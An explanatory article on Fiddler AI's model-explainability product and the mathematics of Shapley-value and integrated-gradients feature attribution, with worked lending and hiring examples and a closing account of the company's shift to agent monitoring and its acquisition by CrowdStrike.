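# Fiddler AI's explainability product and its Shapley-value methods

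## What did Fiddler's explainability product do?

Fiddler AI is a software company in Palo Alto, California, which became known for tools that explain the predictions of machine-learning models. A bank, for example, might pay for such tools because a model trained on past loans gives each new application a score, such as a probability of default, without showing which parts of the application mattered. In Fiddler's *Series A*, a 2019 post about a $10.2 million funding round, co-founder and chief executive Krishna Gade described a hypothetical customer over 65 who asks for a higher credit limit. The model returns a low score, the bank refuses, and its representative does not know why.

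In Gade's story, the bank then runs the model through Fiddler and discovers that the training data covered only people aged 20 to 60, which made this customer an outlier. An explanation of the single prediction can show that the customer's age lowered the score, but the bank must also examine the training data to learn that it included nobody of that age. The product offered tools for both.

Gade and Amit Paka founded the company in October 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs raises $10.2M to develop its artificial intelligence engine* (2019). Gade had been an engineering manager at Facebook, where his team built a system that explained why a story appeared in a user's News Feed. VentureBeat's *Fiddler raises $10.2 million for AI that explains its reasoning* traces the product to that work. Paka had worked on product recommendations in Samsung's shopping apps. Within the first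 year they hired Ankur Taly, who at Google Brain had helped create integrated gradients, a method that uses a model's gradients to explain its predictions.

Fiddler aimed the product at data scientists, business analysts, operations staff, and the people who check a company's models for risk and compliance. Their needs differ. Gade's example for the data scientist was a model that flagged chest X-rays as cancerous. Highlighting the regions behind the prediction showed that the model relied on a radiologist's pen marks, which engineers could then fix. A compliance team needs documents for a review, and the bank's representative needs something to tell the customer.

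In 2019 the engine was still in trials, and Fiddler planned a general release for 2020. Participants included several Fortune 500 businesses in banking, financial technology and model risk management. There is little public information about later customers. The job site Otta lists the online marketplace Etsy and several of the largest US banks, which it doesn't name.

Besides explaining predictions, the 2019 version of Fiddler's product had a module that monitored models in use for outliers, errors and drift (a shift of the incoming data away from the training data), according to VentureBeat. Monitoring might raise an alert that a credit model has begun to refuse far more people than it did last month, and explanations of some of those refusals help an engineer find the input responsible. Over time the emphasis moved towards monitoring. Vanian (2021), in *Why investors are backing this former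 Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup*, introduced Fiddler as a maker of tools for monitoring machine-learning systems. By October 2025 Fiddler's product page, *Explainable AI with AI Observability*, presented explanation as one part of a larger monitoring platform, alongside a generator for the reports that risk and compliance reviews require.

Vanian also briefly described how the software examined a loan-default model by changing inputs such as a person's salary and recording what the model predicted each time. Gade conceded in the same article that explaining predictions often remained hard, for instance when a company had anonymised its data and could no longer easily test the effect of an attribute such as race. Fiddler used Shapley values to work out from the altered inputs and recorded predictions how much each input mattered.

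### Dividing a prediction among its features

A feature is one input to a model, such as an applicant's income or a word in a text. A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one feature moved the model's prediction away from its prediction for a reference input. Fiddler also calls the reference input a "baseline" in its documentation. In lending, the reference input might be another applicant or an invented applicant with typical values.

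The method needs a reference input because the software can't simply delete a number from a loan application. A word is easy to drop from a sentence, as Fiddler pointed out in an introduction to the subject, but a credit model requires some value for income, and zero would mean that the applicant earns nothing. So the software "removes" the applicant's income by replacing it with the reference applicant's.

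Suppose a model predicts default risk using only income and debt. It predicts a risk of 0.20 for the reference applicant and 0.70 for the applicant under review, leaving a difference of 0.50 to explain. The predicted risk is 0.30 with the reviewed applicant's income and the reference applicant's debt, and 0.50 with the reviewed applicant's debt and the reference applicant's income.

Changing one feature at a time gives effects that don't add up to the difference in risk, because the features interact. In this model, a low income and a heavy debt together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Starting from the reference applicant, the change in income adds 0.10 and the change in debt adds 0.30, for a total of 0.40, which is 0.10 too low. Starting from the applicant, restoring the reference income lowers the risk by 0.20 and restoring the reference debt lowers it by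 0.40, for a total of 0.60, which is 0.10 too high. Fiddler's product included a simple method of this kind, "mean-reset", which sets one feature at a time to its average in a reference dataset.

The Shapley value is a rule for sharing out such joint effects. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns a total that depends on who takes part. Fiddler used the comparison of a company paying bonuses. Employees join one at a time, and the company notes how much profit rises with each arrival. What an employee adds depends on who is already there, so the company repeats the exercise for every possible order of joining and pays each employee the average. For a prediction, the features are the employees and the difference in the prediction is the profit. With two features there are only two orders:

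| Order of swapping in the applicant's values | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income, then debt | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The Shapley values are 0.15 for income and 0.35 for debt, which sum to 0.50. Each value includes half of the extra 0.10 that appears only when both features change.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, a paper they wrote at Fiddler, set out the general calculation. Let $x$ be the input to explain, $r$ the reference input and $f$ the model. For any set $S$ of features, build a hybrid input $z(x,r,S)$ that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all others from $r$. The payoff of the set is the change in the prediction:

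$$v(S) = f(z(x,r,S)) - f(r)$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$, among $n$ features, is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[v(\mathrm{pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{pre}_i(O))\Big]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $O$, and $\mathrm{pre}_i(O)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds on arrival. The table above is this formula with $n = 2$.

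Why average over orders, when one could choose some other way of splitting the difference? The usual defence is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Dummy: a feature that never changes the payoff, whichever other features are already in place, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get equal attributions.
- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference, here 0.50.
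- Linearity: if a lender adds the scores of two models together, a feature's attribution for the combined score is the sum of its attributions for the two models.

Changing one feature at a time breaks efficiency, as the totals of 0.40 and 0.60 showed. Always swapping in income first would give 0.10 and 0.40, which does add up, but it would break symmetry, because in a model where two features matter only in combination, whichever came last would get the entire effect. Linearity, another of the four conditions, lets an analyst average attributions over many reference inputs, and Fiddler SHAP, the company's own variant, uses this property.

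The axioms govern how to divide the difference in predicted risk only after someone has chosen a reference applicant. For example, a new reference applicant might have the same income as the applicant under review and the same debt as the original reference applicant. Her predicted risk is 0.30, so the difference to explain shrinks to 0.40. Swapping incomes changes nothing, so income gets zero and debt gets all 0.40. The model and the applicant under review are the same as before, and both sets of attributions satisfy every axiom. Merrick and Taly concluded that satisfying the axioms does not by itself make an explanation relevant, even though their company was selling the method.

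The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The number of orders grows very fast, but what a feature adds depends only on which features are already in place, not on their order, so one prediction for each possible set of features is enough. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ such sets, so each additional feature doubles the work. The example took four predictions; ten features take 1,024, and thirty take more than a billion, all for a single applicant and a single reference input.

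With many features, the software has to estimate Shapley values. The simplest way is to average over a random sample of feature orders. A thousand random orders of thirty features take roughly 30,000 predictions, which is manageable, but the result has sampling error. Fiddler's documentation describes more refined sampling schemes for both Fiddler SHAP and SHAP, the widely used family of methods that applies Shapley values to model predictions.

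The calculation, whether exact or estimated, needs only a model's predictions, so it works with any type of model. This suited Fiddler, whose customers brought their own models, built with tools such as XGBoost and TensorFlow. It also suited lenders. Fiddler reported that they routinely applied Shapley values to their models and often used them to write adverse action notices, the statements of principal reasons that a US lender must give when it refuses credit.

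### From predictions to agents

As businesses adopted large language models, Fiddler extended its monitoring to them. American Bazaar described a platform that tracked hallucinations (made-up answers), leaks of personal information and safety problems, along with older measures such as accuracy and drift. Explanation now served mainly to diagnose problems after an alert.

Fiddler next turned to agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching files or changing a customer's account. On January 27 Fiddler (2026) announced a $30 million funding round and said it wanted to become the neutral "control plane" for agents, roughly a single place from which a company can watch and restrain them. The round brought its total funding to $100 million, by Fiddler's count.

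On November 3 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) announced an agreement to buy Fiddler. It plans to sell the technology as Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon security platform. CrowdStrike did not disclose a price, but CRN's *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of about $400 million. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash, with some stock that vests over time as recipients meet conditions.

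The deal does not appear to have closed yet. EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) still described the acquisition as "proposed" on November 17, and there was no report of its completion by early December. CrowdStrike expects to close it in the quarter ending January 31, 2027.

The product CrowdStrike is buying differs a good deal from Fiddler's 2019 product. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, describes software that tests agents before launch and tries combinations of models and settings to find the least risky one. Once an agent is in use, a group of Fiddler's own models, called Centor, filters malicious prompts and blocks harmful output. One request can set off hundreds of operations, and the software records activity in layers, from the application and session down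 through the agent to traces and individual spans. A trace is usually the record of one request's path through the system, and a span is one step in it, such as fetching a document or calling a model.

Both companies talk about explaining why an agent acted, but tracing an agent's steps is different from attributing a prediction to features. A trace records events that took place. If an agent refuses a refund, the trace can show that it fetched an outdated policy document two steps earlier, which may well be all the engineer needs to know. An attribution divides a single numerical output from one model among that model's inputs, using predictions on inputs that never occurred, like the hybrid applicants above. It could in principle measure how much each sentence of the policy document moved the model towards refusal, if someone first chose a number to represent "refusal". It would not find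 the faulty step in a chain of hundreds. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called Fiddler's technology a "flight recorder" for agents. The comparison fits tracing well, because a flight recorder preserves what happened but investigators still have to work out the cause.

As of July 2026, Fiddler's documentation still covered feature attributions for tabular and text models, with methods including SHAP, Fiddler SHAP and integrated gradients. It is unclear whether these features will carry over into Falcon Observe. The accounts of the planned product by CRN, Otto and Deutscher are all about agents, and none mentions feature attribution.

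## How does Fiddler SHAP differ from ordinary SHAP?

The worked example above compared a loan applicant with one reference applicant, but an explanation usually compares the applicant with many. Ordinary SHAP averages over these reference inputs and returns a single number per feature. Fiddler SHAP calculates a separate set of Shapley values for each reference input and keeps them all, so a user can see how much the comparisons differ. The method comes from Merrick and Taly, who began by showing that techniques built on the same Shapley formula can give different explanations of the same prediction.

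### A model that hires only men

Their example is a moving company that uses a model to score job applicants. The model receives two features, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter, and returns 1 for "hire" or 0 for "no hire". Merrick and Taly considered two such models and one pool of applicants:

| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | Score if the model hires all men | Score if it hires only men who lift well |
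|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | No | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The model that hires all men has an average score of 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to explain for a man who lifts well. The model ignores lifting, so one would expect "male" to get all of that difference.

To calculate the payoff of "good lifter" alone, the software must fill in the applicant's sex. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it, fills in absent features with values from applicants who share the known ones, which is called conditional sampling. Every good lifter in the pool is male, so the expected score is 1 and the payoff is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Knowing only that the applicant is male gives the same payoff, and so does knowing both facts. Whichever feature comes first in the order therefore adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages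 0.05. An auditor reading these attributions would think lifting matters to this model as much as sex does.

Kernel SHAP, the version that estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets, uses marginal sampling, which fills in absent features from the whole pool regardless of the known features. Since 90% of the pool is male, the expected score for a good lifter of unknown sex stays at 0.9, and the payoff of "good lifter" is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The resulting Shapley values are 0.10 for "male" and 0 for "good lifter".

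The model that hires only men who lift well treats its two features alike, and the applicant has both. The applicant scores 1 and the average score is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to explain. Conditional sampling gives 0.028 to "male" and 0.472 to "good lifter", while marginal sampling gives 0.05 and 0.45. "Good lifter" gets much more because nearly everyone in the pool is male, so being male does little to distinguish this applicant. An older method, IME, weights all four combinations of features equally and gives each feature 0.375. These add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5 because IME compares the applicant's score with the average over the four combinations, which is 0.25.

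All these methods satisfy the Shapley axioms for the payoffs they define. Their attributions differ because they fill in absent features from different reference distributions, which are weighted sets of reference inputs.

### One reference input at a time

Merrick and Taly then proved that an attribution against a reference distribution is the average of the attributions against its individual members. They call the comparison with one reference input $r$ a single-reference game, and its payoff $v_{x,r}$ is the one given in the previous section. For a reference distribution $D$,

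$$\phi_i(v_{x,D}) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[\phi_i(v_{x,R})\big]$$

The result follows from the linearity axiom, and the model that hires only men who lift well illustrates it. In a comparison with the 10% of applicants who are neither male nor good lifters, neither feature changes the prediction alone, so each gets 0.5. In a comparison with the 40% who are men but poor lifters, lifting gets the whole difference of 1. The remaining 50% have the same prediction, so both features get 0. The weighted averages are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "male" and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45 for "good lifter", the same as Kernel SHAP's figures.

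So Fiddler SHAP does not produce a different average from Kernel SHAP when both use the same references. What it adds is the spread around that average. Kernel SHAP averages the predictions over all references before it divides anything among the features, and by then the variation between references is gone. Fiddler SHAP divides first and averages last. With $N$ references sampled from the distribution, it has $N$ attributions for each feature, and the standard formula for the uncertainty of a mean applies. The 95% confidence interval is

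$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}_i$ is the mean attribution and $s_i$ the standard deviation of the $N$ attributions. This takes no further predictions, whereas the bootstrap, a common alternative that repeats a calculation on resampled data, would need extra Shapley computations.

The same formula also covers the sampling error from random feature orders if the software draws new orders for every reference, because that error then adds to the spread. It doesn't cover a poor choice of reference distribution, which can still produce a very narrow interval.

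Conditional sampling doesn't fit this scheme because the eligible references change with the set of known features, so there is no fixed distribution to average over.

### Asking a contrastive question

Merrick and Taly wanted the person seeking an explanation to choose the references deliberately. They drew on the view in psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know what separated it from essays that got an A−. Comparing it with every other essay would be less useful.

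In the "formulate, approximate, explain" procedure, the user first formulates a contrastive question, which fixes the reference distribution, for instance all essays graded A−. The software then samples references from that distribution and approximates the Shapley values against each one. Finally, it explains the result by summarising these attributions, with a mean and interval if the mean represents them well and in more detail if it does not.

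They tried this on a model trained on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. Merrick and Taly compared the borrower first with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only:

| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score of the references | 0.14 | 0.05 |
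| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Debt, credit score and income seem to have had nothing to do with the rejection in the first comparison, but each contributes in the second. Recently opened accounts are the main reason in both, so asking the contrastive question changed only the lesser reasons here. Those would still matter to a lender that has to state several reasons.

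The Bike Sharing study shows how a mean attribution can hide large effects. The model predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012, against an average of 151. The hour of day had a mean attribution of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, because large positive and negative attributions nearly canceled. The hour added 140 rentals relative to a group of quiet hours, whose average prediction was 28, and subtracted 247 relative to a group of busy hours, whose average was 375. In over 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature, ignoring sign.

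With a random sample of 100 references, the estimate for the hour was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. The interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals between single comparisons. The official Kernel SHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 references. On the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. This estimates the mean quite precisely, but a user who saw only the mean and its interval would still think the hour hardly mattered.

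In the third study, Merrick and Taly used a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They chose a highly educated person whom the model still scored low, computed attributions against individual references, and grouped the references with similar attributions into five clusters. More than half of the references fell into a cluster of people similar to this person, with low scores and attributions near zero. In a cluster with 4% of the references, capital gains accounted for −0.70 because those people had large gains and this person had none. Education had a mean attribution of −0.01 overall, but −0.47 in the smallest cluster and +0.08 in one with 28% of the references.

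Clustering revealed patterns here that the mean hides, but the authors chose the number of clusters arbitrarily, and a user still has to work out who the people in each cluster are. Each of the three studies explains a single prediction from a five-feature model, and in two of them the authors picked the prediction because it looked odd, so it is unclear how often the mean hides this much.

Fiddler's documentation describes Fiddler SHAP in similar terms. A bank might give a customer one set of reasons for rejecting a loan when it compares the application with others from the same region, and another set when it compares the application with others from the same profession. However, the documentation also says the baseline prediction is usually close to the mean over the training or reference data, so users who want a contrastive answer have to ask for one.

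People may not find such answers easier to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of filling in absent features, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. One of the eight took references only from cases with a particular model output, much as one might use only accepted applicants. Its explanations concentrated on fewer features than the others did, but the odds that a participant called them clear were only 0.68 times the average. The screen looked the same for all eight, so participants may not have known which comparison they were seeing, and a contrastive explanation is hard to understand without knowing which question it answers. None of the eight made participants' decisions reliably more accurate. Conditional sampling raised their confidence the most, with the odds of a higher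 confidence rating 1.58 times those with no explanation.

### True to the model or true to the data?

A drawback of marginal sampling is that it creates inputs that never occur. In the hiring example, it requires the model's score for women who lift well, but the pool contains none. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the problem with two correlated features. Many of the hybrid inputs lie well outside the training data, where the model must extrapolate, so the attributions depend on predictions nobody had reason to check. Defenders of conditional sampling prefer to use only combinations that the data support.

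Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on what the explanation is for. In one test, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result is largely expected, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output moves when that feature is set to the average. The marginal value is still the one that matters to an applicant who wants to know what would change this particular model's decision.

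Chen and colleagues' other test favoured conditional sampling. They took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped, which would help a biologist looking for candidates to study. But when they fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal Shapley values did about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculation for conditional sampling took six hours.

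Crediting features that a model doesn't use can also help in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but the index still received conditional attributions because it correlated with other features. A lender might use the same effect to look for traces of a protected attribute it had removed from its model, although simply checking correlations could find them too.

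I think Merrick and Taly have the stronger argument when the goal is to explain why a model refused someone, because the refusal depends on what the model does with its inputs.

Software has also moved toward marginal sampling. Kernel SHAP uses it by default, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. So do recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Convenience is probably one reason. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends both kinds for different purposes but finds the marginal kind much simpler to estimate.

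Fiddler's documentation is unclear about this difference. It lists as properties of its methods that a feature with no effect on the prediction gets zero attribution, and that features with mutual information share the attribution for the effect of that information. These properties conflict in the hiring example. "Good lifter" has no effect on the model that hires all men, but it carries information about sex, so it would get zero under the first property but a share under the second. Fiddler SHAP, as Merrick and Taly designed it, gives it zero.

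### An unproved assumption behind the intervals

The confidence intervals require an unbiased estimate of each single-reference attribution, meaning one that is right on average over repeated samples. Averaging over random feature orders meets this condition. Fiddler's product, however, used Kernel SHAP implementations, which estimate Shapley values by regression. Over all subsets $S$ of the $n$ features, other than the empty and the full set, the Shapley values minimise

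$$\sum_{S} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

subject to the condition that they add up to the whole difference in the prediction. The weights favour very small and very large subsets. With five features, as in the case studies, there are only 32 subsets in all and the software can evaluate every one. With many features, Kernel SHAP solves the same problem on a random sample of subsets.

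Merrick and Taly wrote in an appendix that they knew of no proof that this shortcut gives an unbiased estimate, or even a valid one. Their experiments showed no sign of bias, but intervals that relied on Kernel SHAP depended on an unproved assumption.

Covert and Lee (2020) proved in *Improving KernelSHAP* that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the number of sampled subsets grows. In 250 runs on a prediction from census data, almost all of the error came from random variation rather than bias. They also built a provably unbiased version, but they recommended the original because the unbiased version's estimates varied considerably more.

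Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, showed that the answer to the open question is no. However many subsets the software samples, there is some chance that they fail to determine a unique solution, so the estimate has no well-defined average. This failure is rather technical and becomes very unlikely in large samples. They also proved that the errors approach a normal distribution and shrink with the square root of the sample size. In a simulation with four features, this theory already predicted the size of the errors accurately at 256 sampled subsets. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, extended such guarantees to finite samples. Their error formula holds well once the number of sampled subsets grows slightly faster than the number of features, which is feasible in practice.

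The assumption is therefore false as stated but nearly harmless in ordinary use. In Fiddler SHAP, however, adding references narrows the interval without reducing a bias that every single-reference estimate shares. With few subsets per reference and very many references, the interval could become narrower than the bias. Using random feature orders or Covert and Lee's unbiased version would avoid this.

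### From one prediction to a shift in many

*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) extends Fiddler's approach from single predictions to drift in a model's predictions as a whole. Monitoring each feature separately isn't enough, because predictions can drift when only the combinations of feature values change. In the paper's small example, each of three features has the same set of values in both samples, but the values are combined differently, and the model's predictions change from 3, 8 and 15 to 9, 8 and 6.

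GroupShapley compares two samples of equal size, such as this month's applications and last month's, instead of a single input and its reference. It measures the distance between the two sets of predictions and divides that distance among "players", which can be features or features within a slice of the data, such as "location on Tuesday". To remove a player, the software replaces its values with the corresponding ones from the reference sample.

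The result depends on the choice of distance. The difference in means is simple, but it is zero when predictions change from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2. The Wasserstein-1 distance detects that change because it sorts both sets of predictions, pairs them in order and averages the absolute gaps. The sorting also determines which record in one sample corresponds to which record in the other.

Shanbhag and colleagues tested GroupShapley on invented data, with a salary formula in place of a trained model. On the second of three days they introduced a bug that wrote "springfield" instead of "Springfield", which made the model treat everyone as living in Centerville and lowered the predicted salaries. The drift over the whole dataset came to $7,022, and GroupShapley attributed the largest share to location on day two. A rival method, which trains a classifier to tell the drifted data from the rest, also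 found the bug at first. But when the researchers added a drift in years of experience, which barely affects the salary formula, the classifier method attributed the drift to experience instead. GroupShapley avoided this error because it measures changes in the model's output. It can take a lot of computation, though, and a planted bug in a known formula is an easy test.

In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) at JP Morgan instead divide a change in the average prediction among changes in the make-up of population subgroups, such as the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000. They define the subgroups by the splits of a decision tree. If the model is a single tree, these changes explain the shift completely. For a model made of many trees, they use the tree that explains the most and report the remainder as "unexplained". For other models, they fit a tree for the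 purpose. Across 250 shifts between states and years in US census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model they tested.

On the salary data, GroupShapley points to location on day two. If ShapShift's tree split on location, it would show that the share of people recorded in Springfield had dropped from 70% to zero, which gives an engineer a better idea of what broke. But ShapShift explains shifts in the average prediction, so it would miss a change in which predictions spread out but their average stayed the same. GroupShapley can detect that change with the Wasserstein-1 distance.

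## What did users see for tables, text and images?

To see why a model gave an applicant a particular score, a Fiddler user opened that prediction in the Explain tab. For a tabular model, whose inputs fit in one row of a table, Fiddler's product guide describes a screen with the applicant's data in a column on the far left and the model's prediction in a box at the upper left. Coloured bars on the right show the attributions, with blue for features that raised the prediction and red for features that lowered it. A thin line above the bars shows the difference between this prediction and the baseline prediction.

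In the earlier example of an applicant with a default risk of 0.70, both income and debt raised the risk, so both bars would be blue. Someone who reads red as a warning would misread the chart for a model that predicts default, taking features that raise the risk for ones that lower it, and vice versa.

Each bar has two numbers. The first is the attribution, 0.15 for income and 0.35 for debt. The second is a percentage, calculated by dividing the attribution by the sum of the absolute values of all attributions. Here that sum is 0.50, so income gets 30% and debt 70%. If income had instead lowered the risk by 0.10 and debt had raised it by 0.60, the total change would still be 0.50, but the absolute values would add up to 0.70, so the percentages would be −14% and 86%.

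The percentages don't show how much the prediction changed. Attributions of 0.0015 and 0.0035 would also appear as 30% and 70%, even though the prediction had hardly moved. Bar lengths can cause the same confusion. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports that some users of SHAP's own charts felt fooled by the changing scale, which made bars long even when every feature contributed little.

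Fiddler designed the screen for business users as well as data scientists. In *How to Design to make AI Explainable*, each input has a slider showing where its value falls in the whole dataset, and a question mark opens help on reading the chart. Filters show the features with the largest effects. A box labelled "Top N" limits how many features appear, so the visible attributions may not add up to the full difference. Fiddler chose a tornado plot, with bars running left and right from a central line, over a waterfall plot, in which each bar starts where the last one ended. It wrote that the waterfall plot had "tested as" less intuitive, but gave no numbers and did not describe the test.

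Customers who did not want to upload their model could still get explanations. Fiddler's *Surrogate Models* describes how the software automatically trains a stand-in made of gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs are added together) to approximate the customer's model. The bars then explain the stand-in's prediction, which is a problem wherever the two models disagree.

### Changing an input by hand

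The bars compare an applicant with a reference, but a refused applicant usually cares about the lender's cut-off. In *Explaining AI*, a talk he gave while at Fiddler, Merrick gave the example of a lender that rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 0.2. One applicant's predicted risk was 0.299 and the average was 0.140, so the attributions had to add up to the difference, 0.159. They did not show which change would bring the applicant's risk below 0.2.

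Fiddler offered what-if analysis, in which the user changes an input and sees how the prediction changes. In the income-and-debt example, suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.40. Changing the applicant's debt to the reference applicant's value lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.30, so the lender would accept. Changing only the income to its reference value lowers the risk to 0.50, which is still too high. Resetting debt lowers the risk by 0.40, more than debt's attribution of 0.35, because the reset removes the whole joint effect of income and debt, while the Shapley value assigns only half of it to debt.

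The user could then ask for an explanation of the altered application. With the debt reset, the risk is 0.30 and income accounts for all of the remaining 0.10 difference. Income's attribution has dropped from 0.15 to 0.10, although the income itself is unchanged. Fiddler said it made such comparisons quick by running 150,000 model predictions in about a second, which is enough, for example, to test 1,500 feature subsets against each of 100 reference inputs.

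Shanbhag and Taly, in *Counterfactual Explanations vs. Attribution Based Explanations*, argued that users need both kinds of explanation. Changing a feature can improve the result even if that feature has almost no attribution. For example, if most accepted applicants have no capital gains, an applicant's lack of capital gains will get little attribution, but having some might secure approval. Changing one feature at a time can also fail. If a model requires both a credit score above 650 and an income above $20,000, an applicant who meets neither requirement will see no improvement from fixing only one.

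A user can change income alone on the screen, but Shanbhag and Taly pointed out that people who raise their income in life usually change their job tenure too. Waiting for a raise adds tenure, while taking a better-paid job resets it to zero, which might lower the score. Moving only the income slider correctly shows how the model responds, but the result may be bad advice because it leaves out the change in tenure.

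### The simpler methods on the menu

Three of the methods in Fiddler's dropdown menu automate what-if analysis by changing one feature at a time. Mean-reset replaces the feature's value with its average in a reference dataset, and zero-reset replaces it with zero. Permutation substitutes several randomly chosen values and averages the differences in the prediction.

If the reference applicant's income and debt equal the dataset's averages, mean-reset returns 0.20 and 0.40, as in the manual analysis. Zero-reset makes sense for debt, since many people have none, but not for income.

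Permutation averages the effects of randomly drawn replacement values. Suppose half of its draws for debt match the reference applicant's debt and half match the reviewed applicant's own. The effects are 0.40 and 0, which average to 0.20. Mean-reset would use a single debt halfway between the two. A model with a sharp threshold might treat that debt as either high or low, so the effect would be 0 or 0.40.

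None of the three methods divides joint effects among features as Shapley values do, but all three need much less computation. With thirty features, mean-reset takes only 31 predictions, so it is reasonable to try first, particularly on a model whose features interact little.

Fiddler's descriptions of permutation conflict. The product guide applies it to one prediction, as above, but Fiddler's Python reference defines it as the loss of performance when a feature's values are shuffled across a dataset. That loss measures how much the model relies on the feature overall and cannot explain why a particular person was refused.

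The menu also grew. Fiddler's *Point Explainability*, an older version of the guide from around April 2024, lists neither permutation nor the reset methods. Both versions list Tree SHAP, which Fiddler disabled by default, and custom explainers, which are explanation methods that customers add themselves.

### Integrated gradients

Another option, integrated gradients, uses a model's gradient, which is the set of slopes that measure how quickly the prediction changes when each input changes slightly. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

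The slopes at the explained input alone can be misleading. A model that is already 99% sure an image contains a dog may barely react to small changes, so all its slopes are close to zero even though the image is full of evidence. Integrated gradients therefore adds up slopes along a straight line from a reference input $r$ to the explained input $x$. For feature $i$ of a model $f$, the attribution is

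$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the explained input. The integral is the average slope for that feature along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the feature's change from its reference value. Like Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the two inputs.

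Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference input and $(1,1)$ as the input to explain. The prediction rises from 0 to 1. Halfway along the line both features equal $\alpha=0.5$, and in general both equal $\alpha$. The slope for $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, or $\alpha^2$, and the slope for $x_2$ is $2x_1x_2$, or $2\alpha^2$. So

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac13,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac23$$

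Shapley values give each feature 1/2. They depend only on the predictions at the four combinations of old and new values, and three of those predictions are 0, so whichever feature changes last adds the full 1. These four predictions would be the same if the model didn't square $x_2$. Integrated gradients uses the slopes at the points in between, where the slope for $x_2$ is always twice the slope for $x_1$.

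Both splits are valid. Integrated gradients seems the better choice when intermediate values mean something, as they do for the brightness of a pixel. A loan applicant can't be halfway between renting and owning a home, so the model's slopes between those two values are of little interest.

The reference input matters as much as it does for Shapley values. If it is $(1,0)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the prediction still rises from 0 to 1, but $x_1$ never changes, so $x_2$ gets all the credit.

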